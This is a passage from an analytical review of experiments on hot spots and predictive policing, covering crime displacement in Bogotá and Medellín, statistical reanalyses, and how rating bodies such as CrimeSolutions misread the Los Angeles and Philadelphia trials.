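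Diffusion of benefits has the opposite effect. If thieves avoid the whole neighbourhood and each control street loses half a crime, the difference shrinks to half a crime per street, or 50 in total, although the patrols prevented 150.

Choosing control streets on the other side of town removes this bias but can still leave the total wrong. Suppose the 50 displaced crimes are spread evenly over a thousand ordinary streets near the treated ones, which would otherwise average one crime each. The comparison with distant controls correctly gives one crime prevented per treated street, but it misses the displaced crimes, which cancel half of the hundred-crime gain. The rise from 1 to 1.05 crimes is too small to detect on any one street. Even the thousand streets together would have 1,050 crimes instead of 1,000, and two groups of a thousand such streets typically differ by about 45 crimes by chance.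 By the arithmetic used for Philadelphia, a trial would need about 6,400 streets near the patrols, and as many far from them, to detect the rise reliably.

### 1,919 streets in Bogotá

Bogotá's mayor took office in January 2016 promising to concentrate police and city services on the 750 streets with the most crime. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes how the city turned this into an experiment. The city started with roughly the worst 2% of its 136,984 street segments by reported crime since 2012, and station commanders replaced about a third of these with streets they knew to be troublesome. That left 1,919 hot spots, some with high crime and others with only moderate crime.

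A lottery gave 756 of the hot spot streets extra patrols for eight months, from February to October 2016. A second lottery assigned 201 streets to better street lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 streets were drawn in both. Officers were supposed to visit each patrolled street at least six more times a day, for at least 15 minutes each time. Their handheld computers recorded their position about every 30 seconds, so patrol time is much better known than in Philadelphia. Treated hot spots got 169 minutes of police time a day, compared with 92 minutes for control hot spots.

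The city hired no more officers, so the extra patrol time came from other streets. The police divide Bogotá into patrol areas called quadrants, with about 130 streets in each. The lottery picked at most two streets per quadrant, so the others each lost only about a minute of patrol a day. But if a minute of patrol prevented as much crime on an ordinary street as on a hot spot, moving police around would not reduce total crime, even if no offender moved.

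Bogotá's hot spots are also close together. Of the 1,163 that did not get extra patrols, 705 were within 250 metres of one that did. If crime moves that far, about 60% of the controls were contaminated.

### Streets with the same chance of a patrolled neighbour

Blattman and colleagues sorted the untreated streets into three distance bands: less than 250 metres from a patrolled street, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They thought it too restrictive to assume, as many economists do, that spillover fades smoothly with distance, because a thief might prefer a good street a few hundred metres away to the one next door.

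If the two outer bands had similar crime levels, the researchers would merge them into a single clean control group. They had set this rule in advance, and the two bands did turn out to be similar. The regression then estimates two effects at once:

crimes = β × patrolled + λ × near a patrolled street + other characteristics + error

Here β is the direct effect on a patrolled street and λ is the spillover onto an untreated street within 250 metres of a patrolled one. Both are measured relative to the clean controls. The full version has the same two terms for lighting and rubbish collection, and the other characteristics include each street's past crime and its police station.

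Comparing the distance bands alone would have been misleading, because the lottery did not decide which streets were near hot spots. Zhong (2025), *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, gives the average number of crimes on Bogotá's ordinary streets during the experiment. Streets within 125 metres of a patrolled street had 0.38, streets 125 to 250 metres away had 0.29, streets 250 to 500 metres away had 0.24, and streets further away had 0.18. The pattern would have been much the same if the patrols had done nothing, because the patrolled streets were in parts of the city with more crime, so these averages alone cannot establish displacement.

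An invented example shows how the researchers dealt with this. A city has 100 central streets with three crimes each and 100 outlying streets with one crime each, and patrols have no effect on any of them. Each central street has so many hot spots around it that the lottery has a 95% chance of putting a patrol nearby, compared with 20% for each outlying street.

| Streets | Near a patrolled street | Far from one |
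|---|---|---|
| Central, 3 crimes each | 95 | 5 |
| Outlying, 1 crime each | 20 | 80 |
| Average crimes | 2.65 | 1.12 |

Geography accounts for all of the 1.5 extra crimes that streets near the patrols seem to have. Weighting each street by one divided by its chance of ending up in its group corrects this. The 95 central streets near a patrol then count as 100, as do the five central streets far from one. The 20 outlying streets near a patrol also count as 100, as do the 80 far from one. The average becomes 2 crimes both near and far from the patrols, and the false displacement disappears. But five streets now represent a hundred, so an unusually high or low number of crimes on those five in one year has a large effect on the result.

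Blattman and colleagues calculated the chances for Bogotá by simulating the lottery many times. They left out 57,695 streets that could never have ended up near a treated street.

The direct comparison needed weights too, because hot spots had different chances of being treated. The lottery gave each quadrant a 60% chance of extra patrols, then drew up to two hot spots within each chosen quadrant. A hot spot in a quadrant with ten of them therefore had at most a 12% chance of being drawn, while one with few others around it could have a much higher chance. Without weights, treated hot spots had 29% fewer crimes than the other hot spots by Zhong's figures (0.94 against 1.31). Blattman and colleagues estimated a 13% reduction using weights, past crime and clean controls.

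### Redrawing the lottery

Ordinary standard errors assume that researchers know which observations are independent. In Bogotá, neighbouring streets usually fell into the same distance band, because one patrolled street put all the streets around it in the nearest band. Blattman and colleagues call this fuzzy clustering. The usual corrections for clustering do not work because these clusters have no fixed borders. As a result of the clustering, the tens of thousands of streets behaved more like a few dozen independent places.

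They used randomisation inference instead, which works in four steps:

1. Assume that the patrols had no effect on any street. Each street would then have had the same number of crimes whatever the lottery had drawn.
2. Redraw the lottery on a computer under the original rules, and put every street in the group that the new draw gives it.
3. Recalculate the estimate from the real crime counts and the new groups. Any effect that appears must be due to chance.
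4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these chance estimates that are at least as large as the real one.

The chance estimates did not average exactly zero once the regression included spillover, so the researchers also subtracted that average from their results. When they left out both the weights and the redrawn lotteries, the estimated displacement was much larger and highly significant.

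### One extra crime for every 60 streets

The table gives the estimates for the eight months. The last column is the effect on each street multiplied by the number of streets, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Effect | Crimes per street | p-value | Streets | Total crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patrols, on the street itself | −0.098 | 0.39 | 756 | −74 |
| City services, on the street itself | −0.133 | 0.19 | 201 | −27 |
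| Extra patrols, within 250 metres | +0.017 | 0.11 | 52,095 | +872 |
| City services, within 250 metres | +0.002 | 0.65 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net | | | | +813 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. A rise of 0.017 is only one extra crime for every 60 streets, but there are so many nearby streets that the total rise is larger than the fall in crime on the patrolled ones. A rise of one crime per 700 streets would have cancelled the 74 crimes that the patrols prevented.

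The estimated net effect is a rise of about 2% in the city's reported crime, with a 95% interval from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. The published article, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), concludes that the programme cannot have cut total crime by more than 2%.

That conclusion rules out less than it seems to, because by Zhong's figures the patrolled streets had only about 700 of the 37,900 crimes in the city during the experiment. Even patrols that stopped every one of them would have cut the total by only about 2%. The interval does exclude a large diffusion of benefits. A net fall of 914 would have required crime on the ordinary streets within 250 metres to drop by about 4%, in addition to the direct effects.

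The estimated rise of 872 crimes is also too large to be displacement alone. A displaced crime is one that would otherwise have happened on a patrolled street, so patrols that prevented 74 crimes can have displaced only about 74. A thief might replace one good target with several poor ones, but nearly twelve is hard to believe. Thinner patrols on the other streets explain little of the rise either. If a minute of patrol prevents the same amount of crime everywhere, the lost minutes would have added about 74 crimes. Most of the estimated rise is probably due to chance, or to some difference between streets that the weights and controls did not remove.

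If every crime the patrols prevented had moved nearby, crime on nearby streets would have risen by 0.0014 crimes per street. The researchers had calculated that the smallest spillover they could detect was 0.02 standard deviations, or about 0.02 crimes per street, which is more than ten times as large. The biggest experiment of its kind therefore could not have detected complete displacement of the crimes its patrols prevented.

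### Property crime and violent crime

The effect may have differed between property and violent crime. For both programmes together, the citywide estimates were 990 more property crimes (95% interval: 316 fewer to 1,941 more) and 177 fewer violent crimes (894 fewer to 347 more). Neither change was significant, but the difference between them was significant at the 10% level (p = 0.07). The estimated fall in violent crime included 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults, about 5% of the city's total for those crimes, but that fall was not significant either.

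Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol looks for another target, but a fight that officers prevent may not happen later or elsewhere. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. A city might reasonably accept some extra thefts in return for fewer killings and rapes.

The evidence for this trade-off is weak. On the patrolled streets, violent crime fell by 0.066 per street from 0.25, which was just significant (p = 0.049), but the result did not hold when the researchers modelled spillover in other ways. The estimated rise in property crime on nearby streets had a p-value of 0.085, and it became a small fall when the researchers counted the patrolled streets nearby instead of recording only whether there were any.

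The crime data are also incomplete, and the recorded locations are uncertain. To report any crime except homicide, victims had to go to a police station and file a formal complaint, and the researchers estimate that official statistics contain only about a fifth of all crimes. They surveyed about 24,000 people to fill the gap, but only on the 1,919 hot spots and a sample of 480 other streets, so the estimates for tens of thousands of nearby streets depend on official reports. When the police corrected their map coordinates in 2016, the old and new crime counts for the same street had a correlation of only 0.35. If police record some of a patrolled street's crimes on neighbouring streets, a fall in crime on the patrolled street will look smaller than it was, and part of it will look like diffusion to those neighbours.

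The first version of the study, Blattman, Green and colleagues' *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), reported that spillovers had outweighed the direct effects on security, but by 2019 the researchers described the direction of spillover as uncertain. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (Zens, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) still cites the 2017 version for the finding that extra crime within 250 metres more than offset any deterrence.

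### Medellín: fewer stolen cars

Daniel Ortega and Santiago Tobón, two of the Bogotá researchers, also worked on the Medellín experiment, which used the same approach on a smaller scale. The researchers identified 967 of Medellín's 37,055 street segments as hot spots. *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, by Collazos, García and colleagues, reports that a lottery gave 384 of them extra patrols for six months. A summary by CEBCP, the crime policy centre at George Mason University, counts 817 hot spots and 334 treated ones, because it joins high-crime segments that touch each other.

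Between May and November 2015, officers visited each treated street seven times a day for about 15 minutes at a time. The researchers used the same distance bands as in Bogotá, redrew the random assignment to test their estimates, and surveyed residents before and after.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Policing Experiment in Medellin Hot Spots* reports that car theft fell by 11% on the patrolled streets. Motorbike thefts, robberies, assaults and homicides did not change detectably. Residents felt safer while the patrols lasted, but not afterwards.

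Car theft also fell in hot spots near the patrolled ones and across the city. According to the bank's summary, there were also fewer assaults in nearby hot spots. Neither summary reports any sign of displacement. If nearby controls benefited, a simple comparison of treated and control hot spots would have understated the patrols' effect, as in the second version of the invented example.

One significant result among five types of crime is weak evidence, since the chance of at least one false positive in five independent tests at the 5% level is 23%. There is some reason to take the car theft result seriously, though, because more complete data make a real effect easier to detect. In Bogotá's survey, victims reported vehicle theft to the police more often than other crimes, because insurers require a police report. Still, if the explanation offered for Bogotá is right, car theft should move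 elsewhere, because it is a crime for gain.

Medellín also has about 60% more police per resident than Bogotá, and organised gangs operate throughout the city, which may limit how much patrols can do about crimes that gangs control. The two teams' summaries also disagree. The Bogotá paper describes an earlier version of the Medellín study as finding no evidence of beneficial spillover, although one of its footnotes mentions the fall in car thefts nearby.

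### Did violent crime move after all?

Statisticians who study interference have reanalysed both experiments. Their results point more towards displacement than the original results did, for violent crime in Bogotá and for crime overall in Medellín.

Zhong objects that randomisation inference in the Bogotá analysis starts by assuming that the patrols affected no street at all. That assumption suits a test of whether patrols had any effect, but it causes problems in a test of whether they affected neighbouring streets, because patrols may well have reduced crime on the patrolled streets themselves. Each redrawn lottery puts some of those streets, with their reduced crime counts, into the groups that are supposed to be untreated, which distorts the estimates expected by chance. In one simulation based on Bogotá, with a direct effect but no displacement, the test detected displacement about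 10% of the time instead of 5%. In another, which included displacement, the test almost never detected it.

Zhong's alternative uses only streets that had no extra patrols in either the real lottery or the redrawn one. It calculates the gap in crime between those near a patrol and those further away, once with the real lottery's groups and once with the redrawn groups. If patrols had no effect on neighbouring streets, the real gap should not tend to be larger than the redrawn one. The p-value is the share of redrawn lotteries in which the redrawn gap is at least as large as the real one. The method can be slightly too lenient in unusual cases, so the strict version halves the threshold, requiring a p-value below 0.05 for significance at the 10% level.

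For violent crime, the p-value for displacement was 0.047 for the number of crimes and 0.027 for whether a street had any. The evidence was still significant at the 10% level after a correction for testing several distances. It disappeared when Zhong tested for effects beyond 125 metres, which suggests that crime was displaced over a short distance. For property crime, the p-values were between 0.33 and 0.49, so there was no sign of displacement at any distance.

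This is the opposite of the original finding. Blattman and colleagues estimated a spillover of 0.001 violent crimes per street within 250 metres (p = 0.61) and concluded that the displaced crime was mainly property crime. If Zhong is right, there is no longer a case for accepting more theft in exchange for less violence. Zhong suggests that some violence in Bogotá is calculated, such as contract killing. According to the mayor's office, contract killings made up only 12% of the city's homicides in 2015.

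The result is too weak to settle the matter. Zhong tested property crime and violent crime separately, and two independent tests at the 10% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The test also gives only a probability, not an estimate of how many crimes moved. The original estimates imply that patrols directly prevented about 50 violent crimes. If all 50 had moved to the 24,571 ordinary streets within 125 metres, violent crime there would have risen by about 2%, which is less than the ordinary chance variation in a total of about 2,800 crimes. So either the patrols prevented more violence than the original paper estimated, or luck contributed to the significant result.

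Zhong also found hints that homicides and sexual assaults had moved more than 250 metres away, but these were not significant after the correction.

*Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (Huang, Li and Toulis, 2025) reanalyses the Medellín data to test whether crime on an unpatrolled street depends on how many of its neighbours have extra patrols. It compares streets with no patrolled neighbours to streets with one, streets with one to streets with two, and streets with two to streets with three or more. The outcome is how much an index of five types of crime had changed since before the experiment.

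Huang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that patrolling one more of a street's neighbours never increases crime on that street. They divided the street network into parts, tested one of the three comparisons in each part, and combined the p-values. The results depend on how they divided the network. With the division that kept the most usable streets, the combined p-values from three versions of the test were 0.004, 0.019 and 0.036, all evidence against the hypothesis. With a more cautious method that used 2,000 random divisions, they were 0.029, 0.095 and 0.179. Huang and colleagues say their tests consistently reject beneficial spillover, but only one of the three cautious versions does so at the 5% level.

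Rejecting the hypothesis also does not show that displacement raised crime on average. The hypothesis covers every street individually, so it is false if crime rose on some streets, even if it fell on most of the others. Two of the three versions of the test are designed to detect rare but large changes. Both analyses could therefore be correct if some streets in Medellín became worse while car theft near the patrols fell on average.

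The evidence was strongest for the step from no patrolled neighbours to one, and weaker for later steps. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that displacement levels off. However, far fewer usable streets had several patrolled neighbours, which would also weaken the evidence for later steps, and they acknowledge that they did not test directly for levelling off.

### What a narrow buffer can miss

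Most criminologists expect diffusion, and a larger body of research supports them. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) cites a 2014 review by Johnson, Guerette and Bowers, which found that diffusion occurs at least as often as displacement. It also cites a 2019 review by Braga and colleagues, in which the great majority of hot spots studies found less crime in the hot spots and no displacement nearby.

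Counting studies by the direction of their results doesn't clearly show whether diffusion or displacement is more common. Blattman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention in particular places, in which about a quarter showed signs of diffusion and about a quarter showed signs of displacement. They also picked out nine hot spots policing studies with more than 15 control areas, of which six found diffusion and three found displacement. A fair coin tossed nine times would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

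Meta-analyses find that, on average, the benefits of policing spread to nearby areas, but Blattman and colleagues doubt the precision of the underlying estimates. In one such review, eight of the thirteen spillover estimates had p-values below 0.001, though the median study had fewer than 30 treated places. Bogotá had 756 treated places, and its estimates were never close to that precise. Many of the older studies probably treated neighbouring areas as independent when they were not, which would make their results look far more certain than they were.

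The older studies also measured spillover only close to the hot spots, usually within one or two blocks, or 100 to 150 metres. A circle with a 150-metre radius covers about a third of the area of one with a 250-metre radius, and about a tenth of the area of one with a 500-metre radius. Diffusion is also most likely in this narrow band, because officers drive through it on their way to the hot spot and offenders can see the patrol car from there. A thief who wants to avoid the police has good reason to go further. A study that checks only the next block could therefore record a real diffusion of benefits and miss displacement a few streets beyond it.

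Some studies also measured nearby crime only after the extra patrols had ended, when displaced offenders might already have returned.

Widening the band makes a small effect harder to detect, because each extra street adds ordinary crime. A wider band also doesn't help if offenders move across town. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such moves entirely and so underestimate displacement. They suggest that police try patrolling clusters of neighbouring hot spots instead of single streets, so that the nearest alternative targets are patrolled too.

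### Roadblocks in Fortaleza

Carvalho and Guerra looked for effects at much greater distances in Fortaleza, a large city in north-eastern Brazil with a severe gang problem. They studied 3,423 police roadblocks from 2012 and 2013. In each, highway police closed off a street for five or six hours, stopped about 100 vehicles, and checked for drunk drivers, missing documents, drugs and weapons. Carvalho and Guerra used the precise locations of the roadblocks and of 68,243 violent crimes to compare small areas at the same time of day and on the same day of the week.

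Violent crime was 35% lower where a roadblock was in place. It rose by 6% immediately afterwards, perhaps because some offenders had waited. Two to three days later it was lower than usual, and the researchers conclude that the two effects cancelled out. In Philadelphia, by contrast, property crime seemed to stay lower in the eight hours after marked cars left. Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement to blocks up to 1.5 kilometres away, six times the distance of Bogotá's inner band. They think the roadblocks worked because they were highly visible, brief and hard to predict.

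The police did not assign the roadblocks at random. Carvalho and Guerra argue that the police chose the places for road safety, not in response to waves of crime, so the timing was close to random. That removes the most obvious bias, but commanders may still have avoided the most dangerous streets on the worst nights. A closed street also has less traffic, and possibly fewer people to rob.

Even if the result is right, it may not apply to ordinary patrols. A roadblock is much more intensive than a few 15-minute visits, and officers who search cars can catch armed robbers on their way to a robbery, who then cannot go elsewhere. In Bogotá, the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests or seizures of drugs and guns, so any offenders they deterred were still free to move elsewhere.

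As in smaller studies, finding no displacement is weak evidence that none occurred. Carvalho and Guerra divided Fortaleza into 2,562 cells. In a cell with the city's average rate of violence, a five-and-a-half-hour roadblock that cut violent crime by 35% would prevent about 0.003 crimes, and all 3,423 roadblocks together would prevent about ten. Even if the police chose places with five times the average rate, the roadblocks would prevent about 50 crimes in two years. If all 50 had moved to other streets within 1.5 kilometres, the increase would have been far too small to detect among 68,243 violent crimes.

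## How reviewers and rating bodies have read the trials

The US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions site rates the Los Angeles programme "Promising" and the Philadelphia one "Ineffective", although the estimated reduction in crime was larger in Philadelphia. Property crime there was 31% lower around the marked cars than in the control districts, while crime in Los Angeles was 1% lower on algorithm days than on analyst days. Neither difference was statistically significant.

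### "Promising" in Los Angeles

CrimeSolutions reports that patrols using the algorithm's map significantly reduced crime "compared with patrols in the control condition", which used the analysts' maps. Mohler and colleagues did not report that result. Their significant finding was that crime fell as patrol time increased on algorithm days (p = 0.022). The slope on analyst days was not significant (p = 0.36), but they did not test whether the two slopes differed, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

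The profile also wrongly describes the reduction as 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol. The 7.4% is the reduction at the average patrol level, about 600 minutes a day in each division. At 1,000 minutes, the same slope would imply about 12%.

Other databases have made similar mistakes, probably because a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other look like evidence that the first works better. CEBCP correctly describes the trial as a comparison between model-based and analyst-based patrols, then rates it "Very Rigorous; Effective". The Inter-American Development Bank's evidence database has an entry titled *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*, which gives the 7.4% as the programme's impact. Anyone who reads the title first is likely to assume that the software beat the analysts by 7.4%.

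### From "No Effects" to "Ineffective" in Philadelphia

CrimeSolutions originally rated the Philadelphia programme "No Effects" and has since changed the label to "Ineffective". Its profile treats the three patrol strategies as three studies but cites the same journal article for each. The table compares the profile with the article by Ratcliffe and colleagues.

| Strategy and crime type | CrimeSolutions | Journal article |
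|---|---|---|
| Awareness, violent crime | 56% rise, significant | 56% rise, p = 0.15 |
| Marked car, violent crime | 24% rise, significant | 24% rise, p = 0.31 |
| Marked car, property crime | 46% fall, significant | 31% fall during patrols, p = 0.21; 46% fall in the next eight hours |

The 46% probably comes from a mix-up over the word "posttreatment". CrimeSolutions reports all its results "at posttreatment", which in most evaluations means after the programme started. Ratcliffe and colleagues use the word for the eight hours after each patrol shift, and 46% is their estimate for those hours. Their p-value for a related measure, whether any property crime occurred in that period, is 0.07, so the 46% may be close to significant or even significant.

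The profile's violent crime results are harder to explain because the percentages match those in the article but the statistical significance does not. The reviewers may have run their own test or taken a result from the project's 2018 final report, which the profile lists as a background source. The profile does not identify the source of the significance result.

Whatever the source, the counts are too small to support the claim. The control districts had 24 violent crimes in their treatment areas, and a 24% rise would make that about 30. If each crime were equally likely to fall in either group, 54 crimes would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 24 about half the time. A 56% rise would make the count about 37, and a split at least as uneven as 37 to 24 would occur about one time in eight. Both calculations ignore the lasting differences between districts, which weaken the evidence further.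 Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop in 2024 that the trial had found no difference in violent crime.

Without these errors, none of the results during the patrols is statistically significant, but that doesn't justify the rating. According to CrimeSolutions' *Evidence Continuum*, "Ineffective" means there is strong evidence that a programme did not have its intended effects. The Philadelphia trial had little chance of detecting even a 60% fall in the grids, so it can't be strong evidence against a smaller one. "Inconclusive" would be a fair description.

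Researchers have complained for years that the ratings site CrimeSolutions labels programmes ineffective when the evidence is mixed or insufficient. The economist Jennifer Doleac told The Trace (2021), a news site that covers gun violence, that such programmes should be labelled "more research needed". The National Institute of Justice, which runs CrimeSolutions, replied that it would review its wording.

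The institute has since changed its rating method too. According to CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025*, programmes rated or reviewed again from 2025 receive a separate rating for each outcome, while older overall ratings stay on the site. The Los Angeles and Philadelphia profiles still have overall ratings. CrimeSolutions' announcement of the change explained that the institute wanted to stop non-significant results from obscuring significant positive ones.

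Separate ratings would be clearer for a programme that reduces burglary but has no effect on assault. They would not have helped in Philadelphia, because with the figures now in the profile, marked cars would presumably get a good rating for property crime and a bad one for violent crime, both based on a few incidents. Giving more prominence to significant positive results is also risky when trials are small, because those results are the most likely to exaggerate the true effect.

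CEBCP handles a null result better. It rates the Shreveport trial "Rigorous; No evidence of an effect", describing the evidence without claiming that the programme failed.

### What the review committees and systematic reviews found

In 2018 the National Academies committee found too few rigorous studies to support a firm conclusion "for or against" either the software or the police tactics used with it. Full evaluations of the Shreveport and Los Angeles trials were in print by then, but the journal article on Philadelphia did not appear until 2020. The committee drew a much stronger conclusion about hot spots policing, which it found reduces crime in the short term, though it found no evidence on long-term effects.

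The committee's wording has held up well because it leaves open the possibility that the software works. The published proceedings of the 2024 workshop record what individual speakers said and are not a new conclusion from the National Academies.

The most relevant systematic review is *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), by Youngsub Lee and colleagues. They put only six of their 161 studies in the top two categories of evidence. They concluded that predictive policing can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh public concerns about it.

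The six studies are a weak basis for the first half of that conclusion, because most of them did not test crime forecasts of the kind that PredPol or HunchLab produced:

- Braga and Bond (2008) tested problem-solving in 34 fixed hot spots, arranged in 17 matched pairs, and reported a 19.8% reduction. This is hot spots policing.
- Wyatt and Alexander (2010) targeted traffic crashes.
- Florence and colleagues (2011) used health service records to direct police to violence. Recorded woundings rose from 54 to 82 per 100,000 people in the treated area, compared with a rise from 54 to 114 in the control area.
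- Carter and colleagues (2021) directed patrols using an index of social harm that combined crime with drug overdoses. They estimated a saving of $38.60 in social costs for every 10.4 minutes of policing. As in Los Angeles, this is an effect per minute of patrol, so it could have the same bias if officers had more time on quiet days.
- The other two are Shreveport, where the review lists no significant effect, and Philadelphia, which it lists as a 31% reduction in property crime without mentioning that the result was not significant.

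The reviewers' list of the six strongest studies omits the Los Angeles trial, the best-known trial of PredPol, although it was randomised, took place in the field and has "predictive policing" in its title. The list also omits the Pittsburgh and Montevideo studies, and it includes a study of traffic crashes. The reviewers may have had good reasons, but these choices make the list of little use for judging PredPol.

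Later accounts have made the six studies sound stronger than they are. The R Street Institute describes all six as randomised, field-tested and accounting for displacement, but according to the National Academies proceedings, only three considered displacement. In one of those three, the Philadelphia study, researchers could test whether crime moved to later hours but not whether it moved to neighbouring streets.

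The R Street Institute's verdict is "adopt with caution". It prefers risk terrain modelling, which Shreveport's analysts tried and rejected, because outsiders can see how it works. It cites evaluations in five cities where police took action at places the method had flagged and crime fell. Those evaluations tested the map and the police response together, so, as in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, another map might have done as well.

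Neither of these reviews lists a randomised trial published after 2021. The most recent results from a randomised trial of forecasting software appear to be those published in 2023 from experiments run in Montevideo in 2015.

### The 16% benchmark

Defenders of predictive policing often cite the evidence for hot spots policing. The best-known summary is the Campbell Collaboration's systematic review of 65 studies. Braga and Weisburd recalculated the review's effect sizes as ratios of crime counts and found a statistically significant average crime reduction of 16%.

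The Campbell Collaboration (2024) estimate is a reasonable guess at what extra police attention does to crime in a hot spot, but it comes from older research. The search for studies ended in February 2017, before the main papers on the Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Montevideo trials had appeared. Only 27 of the 65 studies were randomised, and the programmes varied a great deal in intensity. One of them, Philadelphia's earlier foot patrol trial, kept officers in the hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23% lower than in the control areas. A car that passes through a prediction box between emergency calls is a much weaker treatment.

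The larger problem is that the 16% figure comes from comparing hot spots policing with ordinary policing. A department that already patrols its hot spots would gain only as much as the software's map improves on its current one, which is likely to be much less.

In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's crime when officers were not patrolling them, and the analyst's contained 2.1%. If patrols reduced crime by 16% in either set of boxes and had no effect elsewhere, the algorithm's map would prevent about 0.75% of the division's crime and the analyst's about 0.35%. The software's advantage would be 0.4% of the division's crime, or about four crimes in the 117 days of the test. A trial would need nearly a million crimes under each map to detect that difference with 80% power, and the whole Los Angeles trial had about 2,000.

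This is a rough calculation, and spillover to nearby streets could make the advantage several times larger. But it suggests that even if software forecasts twice as well as an analyst and patrols reduce crime in the boxes, it might still be impossible for any trial to show that the software reduced crime.

### Counting votes

Many summaries of this research amount to vote-counting: sorting studies by whether they found a statistically significant effect and seeing which group is larger. Meijer and Wessels (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, a literature review, concluded that some studies find a decrease in crime while others find no effect. (They also found no empirical evidence for the drawbacks that critics describe, which is likewise an absence of evidence, not evidence of absence.)

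The Los Angeles and Shreveport results do not contradict each other, although only the Los Angeles result was statistically significant. The Shreveport result was compatible with anything from a fall in crime of over a third to a rise of over a quarter, and the 7.4% reduction in Los Angeles is well within that range.

When trials are small, vote-counting is biased towards finding that nothing works. If dedicated patrols reduced crime by 16%, the Philadelphia trial would have had about a 7% chance of finding a significant effect of marked cars on property crime, given the standard error in its treatment areas. The Pittsburgh trial would have had about a 20% chance, judging by its raw crime counts. Both trials would have missed the effect about three times in four, and vote-counting would then have led to the wrong conclusion that the patrols did not work.

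A reviewer who judged the software by whether most trials found a significant effect would become more confident in the wrong answer as trials accumulated. With 25 trials the size of Pittsburgh's, about five would be expected to find a significant effect, and the chance of a majority doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

The alternative is to combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This only makes sense for trials that tested the same thing. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh both compared dedicated patrols of predicted places with no dedicated patrols. Combining Philadelphia's 31% fall in property crime with Pittsburgh's 25% fall in violence gives a 26% fall, with a 95% interval from 1% to 45%. This is just statistically significant, although neither trial's result was significant based on its own counts.

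The combined estimate also leaves out the 24% rise in violent crime under Philadelphia's marked-car patrols. Including it reduces the estimated fall in crime to 22%, with an interval from a 41% fall to a 3% rise. The standard error for the violent crime result is calculated from its published p-value, assuming a one-tailed test. The new estimate is close to the hot spots benchmark, but about 80% of the weight comes from Pittsburgh, where carry-over between weeks could have biased the result in either direction.

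The trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles both compared forecast maps with other crime maps. Combining a 5% fall in crime in Shreveport with a 1% fall in Los Angeles gives a fall of about 1%, with a range from about 7% fewer crimes to 5% more. The Shreveport estimate is so imprecise that it has almost no effect on the combined estimate.

Combining the trials avoids treating "not significant" as "no effect", the mistake behind the "Ineffective" rating for Philadelphia. It does not correct weaknesses in their designs, and five trials of five different programmes are too few for an average to be very informative.

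### What a department would be buying now

CrimeSolutions lists both the Los Angeles and the Philadelphia programme as "Not Active", and neither product is still sold under its old name. According to Ratcliffe and colleagues, Azavea sold HunchLab in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a company known for gunshot detection, which renamed it ShotSpotter Missions. ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, also took over PredPol's clients, so the two commercial products that American police tested in randomised trials now belong largely to one company.

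The R Street Institute reports that companies now mostly sell forecasting as part of larger packages, which they describe as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". Several speakers at the National Academies workshop likewise said that the term "predictive policing" had gone out of use, but that police systems still commonly included the forecasts. Bundling makes new trials harder to run, because a department that buys forecasts together with gunshot sensors and case management software can't easily randomise the use of forecasts alone.

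The ratings are less useful to a buyer because the trials tested software that has since been replaced. The Los Angeles trial tested a 2012 model that used only past crimes in each box, and the Philadelphia trial tested a version of HunchLab that the researchers had restricted. Nobody has published a randomised trial of the packages that replaced them. The R Street Institute argues that agencies should not spend public money on such tools without independent evidence that they work.

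Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, did not run a trial, but according to the R Street Institute they decided that the software gave them little information they did not already have. Officers in Shreveport had said much the same about their maps.

Legislators have concentrated on fairness instead. In 2024 some members of Congress asked the Department of Justice to stop funding predictive policing until recipients could show they would not use it to discriminate. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. That ban is aimed at forecasts about people, so it does not settle whether police should use forecasts about places.
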